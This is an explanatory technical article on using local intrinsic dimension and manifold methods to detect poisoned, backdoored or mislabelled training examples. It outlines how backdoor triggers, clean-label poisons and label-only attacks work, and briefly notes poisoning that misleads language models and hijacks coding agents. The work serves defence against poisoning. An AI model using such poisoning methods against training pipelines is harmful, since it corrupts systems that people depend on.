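# Manifold learning and intrinsic dimension as tools for finding anomalous training examples

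## What are anomalous training examples, manifolds and intrinsic dimension?

An anomalous training example is one that does not come from the process that produced most of a machine-learning training set. It could be a photograph of a dog labelled "cat", or an image that an attacker has altered to change how the trained model behaves. Manifold learning is a family of statistical methods for finding low-dimensional structure in data with many variables. Intrinsic dimension is, roughly, the number of variables needed to describe that structure. Both may help find anomalous examples. If clean examples (those that are not manipulated, mislabelled or out of place) lie on or near a smooth shape, an anomalous example may fit that shape poorly, and the geometry around it may make it detectable.

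People looking for anomalous training examples usually have a large training set of uncertain origin and want to remove what does not belong. For example, the images may come from the web and the labels from crowd workers or another model. Outsiders can add material to such a set quite cheaply. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, by buying expired internet domains that the collection still linked to. That is about 40,000 images, and an attack may need far fewer. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) reports that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a large language model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets can hijack coding agents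 and lead to remote code execution, where an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine.

There are still few documented attacks outside the laboratory, because the attacker needs some control over training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted within a day in 2016; mass emails meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter; and near-identical ransomware samples that someone submitted to the malware service VirusTotal. All of these systems kept learning from new data after release.

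### What can be wrong with an example

Many anomalies are accidents. An annotator might label a dog as a cat, giving an ordinary image the wrong label. A chest X-ray among holiday photographs is an out-of-distribution example, meaning that it comes from a different source than the data the model is meant to learn, though its label may be correct. Unwanted copies fit the definition less neatly, since each copy may be a good example on its own and only the repetition doesn't belong. The repetition also distorts any measurement based on neighbours, because a copied example has a neighbour at distance zero.

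Poisoned examples are ones that an attacker inserted or altered to change the trained model. Some attackers just want a worse model. They can flip labels at random, although NIST notes that this may take a large percentage of the training set, or they can design the poisoned examples more carefully. In one early attack on spam filters, researchers wrote training spam full of words from legitimate mail, so that the filter began to block legitimate messages. This kind of damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged.

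A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a set pattern, called the trigger. In the original 2017 attack, the attacker stamps a small patch on some training images and changes their labels to a target class. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, needed only 250 such images on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, for a poisoning rate (the poisoned share of the training set) of about 0.5%. The attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that the model assigned to the attacker's class, was around 90%. Accuracy on untouched test images stayed at 92–93%, the same as for a model trained on clean data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) also notes that a backdoored model can keep strong accuracy on clean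 inputs and so pass the usual tests, whereas label flipping lowers a model's overall quality.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker makes small changes to an image's pixels but leaves its label correct, so a poisoned picture of a dog is still labeled "dog". Inspecting the images by eye does not help much. Han and colleagues cite a trial in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples produced by 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that altered images but left labels intact.

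An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only the labels, so that no training image contains the trigger. Dey and Islam (2026) study one such attack, FLIP, in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. The attacker first trains models on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data and records how their training proceeds, then searches for label changes on the clean images that make a new model's training follow the same path. On CIFAR-10, flipping 1,500 labels, or 3%, produced an attack success rate of 99.7% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

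There is little reason to expect one geometric signature to cover both FLIP images and clean-label poisons. A FLIP image is a normal image that lies among other normal images, so only comparing its label with those of its neighbors can reveal it. A clean-label poison has a correct label, but the image itself is slightly altered.

### The manifold hypothesis

Suppose someone photographs an object on a turntable while a lamp moves around it. Each 64-by-64-pixel picture is a list of 4,096 brightness values, which makes it a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Only the angle of the object and the position of the lamp change between pictures. Tenenbaum (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, used a similar set of 698 rendered images of a face, which differed in left-right pose, up-down pose and lighting direction. Because only three things vary, these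 images lie on a curved three-dimensional surface inside the 4,096-dimensional space, where almost every other point is an image of visual static.

A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface of low dimension inside a space of many dimensions. It looks flat close to any of its points, as the Earth does to someone standing on it. Meila and Zhang (2023), in *Manifold learning*, give the example of an ethanol molecule, which has nine atoms and therefore 27 spatial coordinates. Most of its variation comes from two groups of atoms that rotate about the middle of the molecule, so its configurations trace out a two-dimensional surface shaped like a doughnut.

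The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that real data generally behave like this. The usual argument is that coherent structure in the world produces "strong correlations between inputs", which keep observations close to a smooth surface. *Rehabilitating Isomap* (2020) quotes this argument from the computer scientists Sam Roweis and Lawrence Saul. The idea remains a hypothesis, and natural photographs or web text are much less tidy than images of a face under a lamp.

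### What manifold learning does

Manifold learning tries to recover the sheet from the points. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, fits the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface with the smallest total squared distance to the points. This works badly when the data curve. Tenenbaum's illustration is a "Swiss roll", a two-dimensional sheet coiled up in three-dimensional space, where two points on neighbouring layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. PCA in effect uses the straight-line distance, and it overestimates the dimension of both the roll and the face images.

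Isomap, which Tenenbaum's paper introduced, measures distance along the surface instead. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, estimates long distances by adding up short hops through this network, and lays the points out in a few dimensions so that straight-line distances match the hop distances as well as possible. On the faces, its three coordinates had correlations of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.92 with the two pose angles and the lighting direction. As *Masking Strategies for Image Manifolds* (2016) explains, locally linear embedding finds the weighted mix of a point's nearest neighbours that best approximates that point. It then looks for positions in fewer dimensions where the same weights still rebuild every point, so it doesn't need to compute long distances.

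Both of these methods start by finding each point's neighbours, as do practically all manifold learning algorithms, according to Meila and Zhang. That first step is often enough for finding anomalies, which doesn't require the finished map. Anomalous examples can also disrupt manifold learning. A stray point in the gap between two layers of the Swiss roll can link them, and a single false shortcut like this may corrupt many of Isomap's distances.

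### One dimension for the data set, or one for each point

Global intrinsic dimension is a single number for a whole data set, while local intrinsic dimension (LID) is computed for each point from the points around it. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) describes global methods as assuming the same dimension everywhere and local methods as allowing it to vary between regions. A point's LID reflects how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from it. If the data lie on a curve, doubling a small radius around the point roughly doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a sheet the number roughly quadruples, and in *d* dimensions it grows by a factor of about 2 to the power *d*.

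Only the local version can score individual examples, and it varies within real data. Bac and Zinovyev (2020), in *Local intrinsic dimensionality estimators based on concentration of measure*, measured it on Tenenbaum's faces and got values close to the expected three nearly everywhere, with some scatter. In a collection of handwritten digits, the "1"s had a much lower local dimension than the rest. They suggest this is because a "1" can vary in fewer ways than other digits. The letters "i" and "l" in a similar collection, and trousers in a collection of clothing pictures, also had a much lower local dimension than the rest. Allegra, Facco and colleagues (2019), in *Data segmentation based on the local intrinsic dimension*, found regions of different dimension in many data sets. These regions matched meaningful differences, such as those between folded and unfolded states of a protein, or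 between firms with different levels of financial risk.

These results show that local dimension can pick out groups of points without any labels. They also show that local dimension differs greatly within clean data, so an unusual value alone is weak evidence that an example does not belong. For example, a clean "1" would have an unusual value among clean "8"s.

### Representations

All of this requires a meaningful distance between examples, which raw data seldom provide. Shifting a photograph of a dog by a few pixels changes nearly every brightness value, and two sentences with the same meaning may have no words in common. Most methods therefore replace each example's raw data with a representation, which is the vector that a neural network computes for that example at some layer. In an image network, the first layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers respond to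 features closer to what the picture shows.

Tran and colleagues tested how much this matters for backdoors. They took 5,000 clean images from one class, added 500 poisoned ones, and looked for a direction that separated the two groups. They found none that their method could use in the raw pixels, because the images differ in so many other ways. In the representations of the network trained on the data, the direction of greatest variation clearly separated the poisoned images from the clean ones. They attribute this to training, which amplifies whatever part of the vector carries the trigger because the trigger strongly predicts the attacker's label.

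An example's local dimension therefore depends on the example itself, the network and layer that produce the vectors, and which other examples are nearby.

### How to score a detector

A detector gives each example a score, and the user deletes the examples above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of anomalous examples deleted, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples deleted. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random anomalous example above a random clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and an AUC below 50% means that clean examples tend to score higher than anomalous ones.

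The AUC can flatter a detector badly when anomalies are rare. In one of Dey and Islam's experiments, 1,500 of 50,000 images had flipped labels, and the attack aimed to make the model classify triggered trucks as deer. They compared two ways of catching 90% of the flips:

| Detector | AUC | Clean images deleted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How poorly the trained model fits each label | 89.3% | 14,382 | about 30% |
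| Comparison with each class's average representation, from an outside network | 99.6% | 69 | about 0.14% |

The first detector has an AUC of 89.3% but discards nearly a third of the clean data. This problem gets worse as the poisoning rate falls. If 0.01% of examples are poisoned, a detector that catches all of them with a false positive rate of 1% still deletes about a hundred clean examples for each poisoned one.

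A detector with a higher AUC can still be worse at cleaning a training set. In an attack meant to make a model label dogs as cats, a standard tool for finding label errors had an AUC of 95.9%, against 95.1% for the class-average comparison. Dey and Islam then deleted the same number of images with each method and retrained. The attack success rate was 67.3% after cleaning with the label-error tool and 25.7% after cleaning with the class-average comparison. The AUC depends on how all 50,000 images are ranked, but deletion removes only the highest-ranked ones.

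### Screening a training set is not screening inputs

Many geometric detectors were developed for a different task, screening the inputs to a trained model. They typically look for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make the model err. Han and colleagues point out that such an attack leaves the model uncorrupted. The model's representation was fixed before the bad input arrived, and the defender often has plenty of clean data for comparison.

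Someone cleaning a training set may have neither advantage. The neighbours of a suspicious example come from the same unvetted collection, and several hundred similar poisons can be one another's neighbours, which makes each look well surrounded. Some detectors need a small reference set of examples known to be clean, but it is hard to confirm that examples are clean when inspectors miss most clean-label poisons. Han and colleagues report that one detector fell below the random baseline when just one of the 100 images in its reference set was poisoned.

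The more serious problem is that the anomalies may already have shaped the representation. Dey and Islam isolated this effect in the dogs-to-cats attack by keeping the detector fixed and changing only the source of the vectors. The detector scored each image by the share of its nearest neighbours that had a different label. On vectors from the model trained on the poisoned labels, its AUC was 54.6%, barely above the 50% expected from chance. On vectors from DINOv2, a public image network that had not been trained on these labels, it was 96.7%. When they retrained the original type of network on clean labels, the AUC rose to 99.5%. The detector therefore failed because the model had fitted the false labels, which placed the flipped images among the class they were mislabelled as, and not because the training was supervised.

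The effect reversed for a detector that ignores labels. Activation clustering splits the vectors within each class into two groups and treats the smaller as suspect. Inside the target class, it reached an AUC of 90.3% on the poisoned model's vectors and 12.2% on those from DINOv2. The poisoned model had learned the backdoor and separated the affected images from the rest, as in the experiments of Tran and colleagues, but DINOv2 had not learned it. An untainted representation can therefore restore one signal and remove another. Good results on inputs to a finished model are weak evidence about either signal, because those inputs played no part in training the model and so could not have tainted its representation.

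## How is the dimension around one example estimated, and how reliable is it?

Because the dimension sets how fast neighbours accumulate with distance, counting them at two radii is enough to work it out. In *m* dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the *m*-th power of its radius. If balls with radii r₁ and r₂ have volumes V₁ and V₂, then V₂/V₁ = (r₂/r₁)ᵐ, and taking logarithms gives

m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

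With real data, the number of points inside each ball is used in place of its volume. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) illustrates this with neighbourhoods of about 120 points, whose radius is increased by a factor of 1.4. The wider ball would hold about 168 points on a curve, about 235 on a sheet, and nearly 3,500 in ten dimensions. Only the relative increase in the number of points matters, so a crowded region and a sparse one can have the same dimension.

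The answer still depends on which two radii one picks. Houle (2017), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality I*, removed this dependence by working with probabilities and shrinking the radius to nothing. Let F(r) be the probability that a new example from the same source falls within distance r of the point. Compare F at r with F at a slightly larger radius, apply the formula above, and let the difference between the radii go to zero. The result is

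LID(r) = r·F′(r) / F(r)

where F′(r) is the rate at which F grows with r. In other words, LID(r) is the percentage growth in F for each 1% of growth in the radius. The local intrinsic dimension of the point is the limit of LID(r) as r goes to 0. If F(r) = c·rᵐ near the point, then F′(r) = c·m·rᵐ⁻¹ and the formula gives exactly m. The constant c, which reflects how crowded the region is, cancels out.

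When examples are spread evenly over a smooth surface, this limit equals the dimension of the surface. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* that real data rarely meet these conditions, so LID need not be a whole number.

### From distances to an estimate

In a finite data set, the radius can't shrink to zero because the neighbours run out first. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, offers a way around this. Its main result is that, far enough out, the tail of almost any familiar distribution follows one simple family of curves, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) compare this result to the central limit theorem in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*.

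An example's nearest neighbours are extreme in this sense because their distances from it are the smallest. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues used this in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* to show that, within a small radius w, the fraction of neighbours closer than x is approximately x/w raised to the power LID. Estimating LID therefore only requires fitting one exponent to a few short distances, without knowing how the whole dataset is distributed.

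The maximum likelihood estimate is the exponent that makes the observed distances most probable. For an example whose k nearest neighbours lie at distances r₁, r₂, …, rₖ, in increasing order, it is

LID ≈ −1 / (mean of ln(rᵢ/rₖ))

Suppose an example has four neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The logarithms are −0.693, −0.357, −0.105 and 0, their mean is −0.289, and the estimate is about 3.5. If the neighbours were at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 instead, the estimate would be about 1.1. In high dimensions, neighbours tend to lie near the outer edge of the ball because most of the volume is there. Multiplying all the distances by the same number doesn't change the estimate. An exact copy of the example breaks the formula, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and the estimate becomes 0.

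Levina and Bickel had earlier derived almost the same formula in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* by treating neighbours as random arrivals in an expanding ball. They leave out the zero for the outermost neighbour and average over k − 1 distances, or over k − 2 to remove a bias. In the example with four neighbours, this gives 2.6 or 1.7, so the choice of convention alone can halve the estimate. With 100 neighbours, the versions differ by only about 2%. If every example has the same k, the choice rescales all the scores by the same factor and does not change their order.

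### How many neighbours to use

Too few neighbours make the estimate noisy. Levina and Bickel approximate its standard deviation as m/√(k − 3), where m is the true dimension and k is the number of neighbours. If the true dimension is 10, this is about 2.4 with 20 neighbours and 1.0 with 100. Amsaleg and colleagues also give a confidence interval for a single example's estimate. At the 95% level, it runs from roughly 7 to 18 for an estimate of 10 from 20 neighbours.

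Too many neighbours introduce bias, because the ball then includes data that have little to do with the example. Péter, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation*, illustrate this with a "lollipop", a two-dimensional disc attached to a one-dimensional stick. Around a point in the disc, the number of neighbours first grows with the square of the distance, as it should in two dimensions. Once the ball reaches past the disc, the growth slows to that of a line. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect bias to increase with the number of neighbours, k. Estimators of this kind assume that the surface is flat and the data are evenly spread within the ball, and both assumptions become less accurate as the ball grows.

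Levina and Bickel saw both problems in simulations. For points from a five-dimensional Gaussian (a round cloud, densest in the middle), the estimate was too high with very few neighbours and close to 5 with ten. With more neighbours it drifted below 5. This drift shrank with sample size and grew with dimension. They chose to average the estimates for k from 10 to 20.

Local dimension is hard to estimate in high-dimensional data because even an example's nearest neighbours are far away. Suppose 15,000 points are spread evenly through a ball centred on the example. In two dimensions, the nearest 20 lie within about 4% of the ball's radius. In 100 dimensions, they extend to about 94% of it, so an estimate meant to be local depends on the shape of the whole cloud, including its edges. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) reports a test on 15,000 points from a 100-dimensional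 Gaussian cloud, where the maximum likelihood estimate was well below 100. This matters for neural-network representations, which often have hundreds of coordinates, though their intrinsic dimension may be much lower.

Noise makes the correct dimension less clear. Levina and Bickel generated points scattered slightly around a line in five-dimensional space. A hundred such points looked like a line, but 2,000 filled in the space around it and raised the estimate. Both answers are valid, since the data are one-dimensional from a distance and five-dimensional up close. Collecting more data can therefore change an example's LID estimate even if the example stays the same.

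Estimators disagree even on synthetic data. For Tenenbaum's face images, Bac and Zinovyev's estimates were close to 3, while Levina and Bickel's averaged 4.3. Levina and Bickel argue that about 4 is reasonable because two-dimensional images of a turning head need more than one basic view.

### Finding neighbours inside a batch

A full neighbour search over 50,000 images requires about 1.25 billion pairwise comparisons, and it must be repeated whenever the network changes the images' representations. A common shortcut is to draw a random batch of, say, 100 representations and look for each example's neighbours only among those, which reduces the total to about five million comparisons.

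Neighbours within a batch are much farther away than neighbours in the full dataset. Péter and colleagues explain that finding k neighbours in a random fraction r of the data is like using k/r neighbours in the full set. The 20th-nearest neighbour in a batch of 100 therefore corresponds to roughly the 10,000th-nearest among 50,000 images. In CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 training images, a neighbourhood of that size has to include other classes. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a batch of 100 also contains no poisoned examples about 60% of the time, so even a tight cluster of them is usually missing from the comparison.

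Péter and colleagues studied a more careful version that averages the estimates from several random subsets. They tested it on 19 synthetic data sets with known dimensions, most with 2,500 points, using ten subsets per estimate. Averaging reduced the error of all three estimators they tried in almost every case. However, they picked the best settings for each data set by comparing the estimates with the true dimension, which is unknown for real data. Even their smallest subsets contained about 4% of the data, whereas a batch of 100 from 50,000 images contains 0.2%.

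They recommend 5 to 10 neighbours and subsets of up to half the data. They suggest smaller subsets when the main goal is to rank examples reliably, because a bias that affects every example in the same way has little effect on the ranking.

Adding smoothing, which replaces each example's estimate with the average over its neighbours, improved the results further. Smoothing works well for measuring the dimension of a region, but it probably makes a lone anomaly harder to find because it blends the anomaly's estimate with those of the clean examples around it.

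### Local PCA and the two nearest neighbours

Local principal component analysis (PCA) applies PCA to the same neighbours alone and measures how much they vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. On a two-dimensional sheet, two of these variances should be large and the rest close to zero, so the estimated dimension is the number of large variances before the sharp drop.

Curvature makes the drop less clear, because a large enough piece of a sphere bulges out of any flat surface and the bulge looks like an extra dimension. In *Manifold Dimension Estimation via Local Graph Structure* (2025), local PCA's estimates for 1,000 points on a five-dimensional sphere rose as the neighbourhood grew, while estimators that allowed for curvature were steadier. Local PCA's estimate also cannot exceed the number of neighbours, k, because k neighbours can vary in at most k independent directions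 around a point.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, uses only the ratio between the distances to an example's first and second neighbours. By the power law above, the first neighbour is less than half as far away as the second with probability 2⁻ᵈ, which is 50% on a line, 25% on a sheet and about 0.1% in ten dimensions. Because both neighbours are so close to the example, TwoNN is less affected by curvature and changes in density. But a single ratio gives a very imprecise estimate of *d*, so the method has to pool ratios from many points. TwoNN was designed for whole data sets, and a local version has to pool the ratios within a neighbourhood.

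### Estimating dimension with a diffusion model

Some newer estimators use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion, instead of searching for neighbours. The model is trained to remove various amounts of random noise from examples. To do this it has to learn where the data are, and researchers can estimate the local dimension from what it has learned.

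If data lie on a line in three-dimensional space, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ turns the line into a fuzzy tube. Halving σ halves the tube's width in both directions perpendicular to the line, so its cross-section shrinks to a quarter and the density of points on the line quadruples. In general, if the data lie on a *d*-dimensional surface in a *D*-dimensional space, the noise spreads them in D − d perpendicular directions. For small σ, the density at a point on the surface is then proportional to σ raised to the power −(D − d). A plot of log density against log σ therefore has a slope of d − D, and adding D gives the dimension.

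An earlier method, LIDL, trains a separate generative model at each of several noise levels and fits a line through the resulting densities. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, found a way to calculate the slope from one existing diffusion model. They used the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes as noise spreads it out. Their estimator is called FLIPD:

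FLIPD(x) = D + σ²·(tr(∇s) + ‖s‖²)

Here s is the score, the direction and steepness of the fastest increase in log density. The diffusion model supplies it at noise level σ, after rescaling x to match the noisy data. ‖s‖² is the score's squared length, and the trace, tr(∇s), adds up how fast the score changes along each of the D coordinates.

The formula is easy to check for a flat surface. On the surface, the score is close to zero when the noise is small. Away from the surface, the score points back towards it and changes at a rate of −1/σ² in each perpendicular direction. There are D − d of these directions, so the trace is about −(D − d)/σ². The formula then gives D − (D − d) = d.

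The user still has to choose a scale, which is now set by σ instead of k. Kamkari and colleagues tested FLIPD on a doughnut-shaped surface with a circular string running through its middle. For points on the doughnut, FLIPD estimated a dimension of about 2 at low noise but about 1 at high noise, because a doughnut looks like a ring from far away. Extremely low noise makes the learned score unstable. They therefore calculated FLIPD at 50 noise levels and picked the one where the curve of estimates bends and levels off.

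Kamkari and colleagues proved that this slope gives the right dimension, but their proof covers only flat surfaces, which are unrealistic for photographs. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) extends the proof to smooth curved manifolds, and to collections of manifolds with different dimensions if there is a gap between them. The extended proof assumes that the density is continuous and above zero at the point, and that the data do not spread too widely along the manifold.

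There is also a proof for noise that is uniform inside a small ball. In that case, LID is the rate at which the log probability inside the ball grows with the log of its radius, which is the same as Houle's definition. Neighbour-based and diffusion-based estimators therefore estimate the same quantity. However, the proof assumes a perfectly learned score and describes only what happens as the noise goes to zero. It also covers only points on a manifold, and a poisoned example may not lie on one.

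### How large the errors are

Researchers can measure an estimator's error only where they know the true dimension, which usually means using synthetic data. Das, Iosue and Albert (2025) argue in *HomID* that the usual test shapes, such as spheres, are too easy because they curve equally in all directions. Their benchmark has five families of shapes that bend by different amounts in different directions. One family, for example, represents every flat subspace of a given size within a larger space. Each shape has the same dimension, density and geometry at every point, which separates the effect of uneven bending from that of uneven density.

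Das and colleagues tested six estimators on samples of up to 10,000 points. TwoNN had the smallest average error, at 11.5% of the true dimension, followed by local PCA at 12.1% and maximum likelihood at 19%. The other three averaged between 21% and 122%. DANCo had the worst average, mostly because it gave more than six times the true dimension for one family. Nearly all the estimators did worse on these families than on spheres of the same dimension with the same number of points, except for one way of placing the subspace family in space. Das and colleagues don't know why that case was easier.

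To test uneven stretching directly, they multiplied each coordinate by a different random factor. This clearly increased the errors on spheres but had little effect on the HomID shapes, which were already uneven. Local PCA made errors because stretching a sphere made the sharp drop in variance that marks the dimension less distinct, and because one HomID family had a sharp drop in the wrong place. They do not claim that uneven geometry fully explains the errors. Adding random noise had little effect until it was about as large as the data, but that test used 200 neighbours, and such a wide neighbourhood may hide the effect of fainter noise.

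HomID did not include diffusion-based estimators. Kamkari and colleagues had reported good results for one such estimator, FLIPD, on synthetic data. In one test, points came from flat surfaces with 10, 30 and 90 dimensions inside a 100-dimensional space. FLIPD was off by 1.3 dimensions on average, compared with about 20 for local PCA. These tests used simple fully connected networks. With UNets, the more elaborate networks that image generators normally use, the bend in the curve no longer gave sensible estimates, and the results depended heavily on the type of network.

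Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, used UNets and found much larger errors in higher dimensions. The errors come from the trace in the FLIPD formula, which adds up contributions from every direction. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates. If its manifold has 100 dimensions, nearly 3,000 directions are perpendicular to it, and small errors in the learned score can add up across those directions and overwhelm the estimate.

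Osada's remedy is to count directions instead of adding up their values. The method uses the Hessian of the negative log density, a matrix whose eigenvalues describe how sharply the density curves along the matrix's main directions. When the noise is small, the eigenvalues are close to 0 for directions along the manifold and close to 1/σ² for perpendicular directions. A smooth filter converts small eigenvalues to about 1 and large ones to about 0, so the filtered values add up to about the number of directions along the manifold. Building the full matrix would take too long, so Osada estimates this sum from a few random directions.

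The table gives the average error in dimensions. The "curved mixture" combines surfaces with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions. In both individual tests, the data lie in a 3,072-dimensional space.

| Estimator | Flat, 900 dimensions | Curved mixture | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local PCA | 891.0 | 73.5 | 336.1 |
| FLIPD | 7.8 | 1,240.9 | 307.4 |
| Hessian spectral filtering | 11.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

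FLIPD was slightly better on the flat data, but on the curved mixture its average error was more than six times the largest true dimension. Local PCA had the same error of 891 when the 900-dimensional data lay in a 1,024-dimensional space. It could have overestimated by at most 124 there, so it must have put the dimension at around 9. Osada gave local PCA 200 neighbours and reports that more did not help.

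Some of FLIPD's failure may come from the choice of network. On curved mixtures of 10, 25 and 50 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space, Kamkari and colleagues measured an error of 3.9 for FLIPD with a fully connected network, while Osada measured 13.7 with a UNet. The new method also depends on a well-trained model, although cutting the training data from 500,000 examples to 50,000 raised its error on one curved mixture only from 6.9 to 7.5. Osada notes that it is unclear how to check whether a model has learned the right curvature from real images.

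### Ranking examples

For finding anomalies, ranking examples correctly by dimension matters more than estimating each dimension accurately. An estimator that gave every example half its true dimension would still rank them perfectly. Kamkari and colleagues measured ranking separately, using a concordance index, roughly the share of pairs in the correct order. On surfaces of 10, 80 and 200 dimensions in an 800-dimensional space, FLIPD's estimates were off by 14.3 dimensions on average, but its concordance was a perfect 1.00.

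Noise in the estimates can cause a detector to rank examples wrongly even without any bias. Suppose a clean example has a true local intrinsic dimension (LID) of 10 and an anomalous one has 12. If Levina and Bickel's approximation held exactly and the two estimates were independent, the anomalous example would get the higher estimate about 71% of the time with 20 neighbours and 90% of the time with 100. A detector that relied on this difference would therefore have AUCs of about 0.71 and 0.90. Using more neighbours helps only while the neighbourhood stays local.

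Bias distorts the ranking when it varies between examples. HomID contains two versions of the same subspace family that have the same true dimension but are placed differently in space. Maximum likelihood had an average error of 14% on one and 17% on the other, while the estimates within each version varied by about 3 percentage points. A data set that mixed the two might therefore rank examples partly by how their region bends. Comparing examples within a class, with the same k and the same reference points, should remove some of these differences, but a class can contain regions of different shapes.

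Photographs have no true dimension to check the rankings against, so Kamkari and colleagues compared the rankings with each image's size as a compressed PNG, a rough measure of visual complexity. For CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.82 for FLIPD and 0.30 for local PCA. FLIPD's ranking of real images is therefore far from random, but much of it reflects how detailed a picture is, so a busy but clean photograph could rank as high as an anomalous one.

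## Does manipulation raise or lower an example's local dimension?

Ranking examples by LID helps only if the anomalous ones fall mostly at one end and the user knows which end. Most researchers have expected the high end, based on experiments with adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that make a trained model err) and older work on outliers. In both settings, the unusual points were mostly isolated among normal ones. Poisoned training examples can come in groups of several hundred, and this grouping can lower their LID instead of raising it.

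### Adversarial inputs

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) gave a geometric reason to expect adversarial examples to have high LID in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. An adversarial change can alter every pixel, so it can push an image in thousands of directions, nearly all of which lead off the surface where normal images lie. The altered image probably ends up close to several surfaces, such as those of its true class and the class the model mistakes it for. Its neighbours then come from more than one surface and together span more dimensions than any single surface does.

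LID might therefore reveal something that density does not. In one of their illustrations, a normal point and an adversarial point each have 50 neighbours at an average distance of 0.19, so density measures can't distinguish them. The estimated LID is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial point.

To test the idea, Ma and colleagues trained networks on three sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers). For each test image that the network classified correctly, they made an adversarial copy and a copy with random noise as large as the adversarial change. They estimated each version's LID at every layer, using the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a batch of 100 normal images. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to recognise the adversarial copies from their LIDs across the layers.

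This detector had AUCs of 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN against the strongest of five attacks. Its worst result was 82.4%, on CIFAR-10 against a simple single-step attack. A detector trained only on that attack still had an AUC of 93.3% against the strongest one, which suggests that different attacks affect LID in similar ways. At the network's final layer, the adversarial copies of CIFAR-10 images had clearly higher LIDs than the originals, while the noisy copies had about the same LIDs. The difference emerged only in the last few layers.

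These AUCs come from a classifier that was trained on labelled attacks and could use a high LID at any layer as evidence for or against manipulation. They could be high even if the attacks lowered LID at some layers, so the final-layer comparison is better evidence of whether attacks raise or lower LID. The test was also fairly easy, because all the neighbours were normal images and Ma and colleagues had discarded the normal images that the network misclassified, which may be the ones that most resemble attacks.

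The detector's performance depends on the attack's settings. The strongest attack, by Carlini and Wagner, has a confidence setting that controls how far the model's score for the wrong answer must exceed its score for any other. Ma and colleagues had used the lowest setting. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, raised the confidence from 0 to 40 and trained a new detector for each level. On CIFAR-10, the AUC fell from 99.1% to 82.9%, and the share of attacks detected fell from 89% to 40%. On MNIST, the AUC fell from 89.2% to 77.8% at a confidence of 30, then recovered slightly.

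A detector trained on all five confidence levels caught only 45% of the low-confidence attacks on CIFAR-10, half as many as one trained on those attacks alone. This suggests that strong and weak versions of the same attack have different LID patterns, at least as far as a logistic regression can use them.

Lu and colleagues also created attacks on one network and used them against another. Some of the detection rates look worse than they are because the attacks rarely worked on the second network. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 1% of the low-confidence Carlini–Wagner attacks, but the second network still classified 96% of those images correctly. A high-confidence attack on MNIST is a fairer test, because the network classified fewer than 2% of the altered digits correctly. The detector caught 31% of them.

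The confidence results fit poorly with the view that a larger change means a higher LID. More confident attacks generally need larger changes, so on that view detection should have become easier. One plausible explanation is that a high-confidence attack moves the image deep into the wrong class, where its neighbours in the late-layer representations may be much like those of a normal member.

### Isolated outliers

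Von Brünken, Houle and Zimek (2015) linked unusual points to high LID before the work on adversarial examples. In *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, they generated points on three lines and two planes in three-dimensional space and scattered random noise points around them. The LID estimates were close to 1 for points on the lines and close to 2 for points on the planes, but much higher for most of the noise points. A point far from any line or plane is at a similar distance from many of the other points, so a small increase in the radius around it takes in many neighbours at once. The formula gives a high dimension when the number of neighbours grows this quickly.

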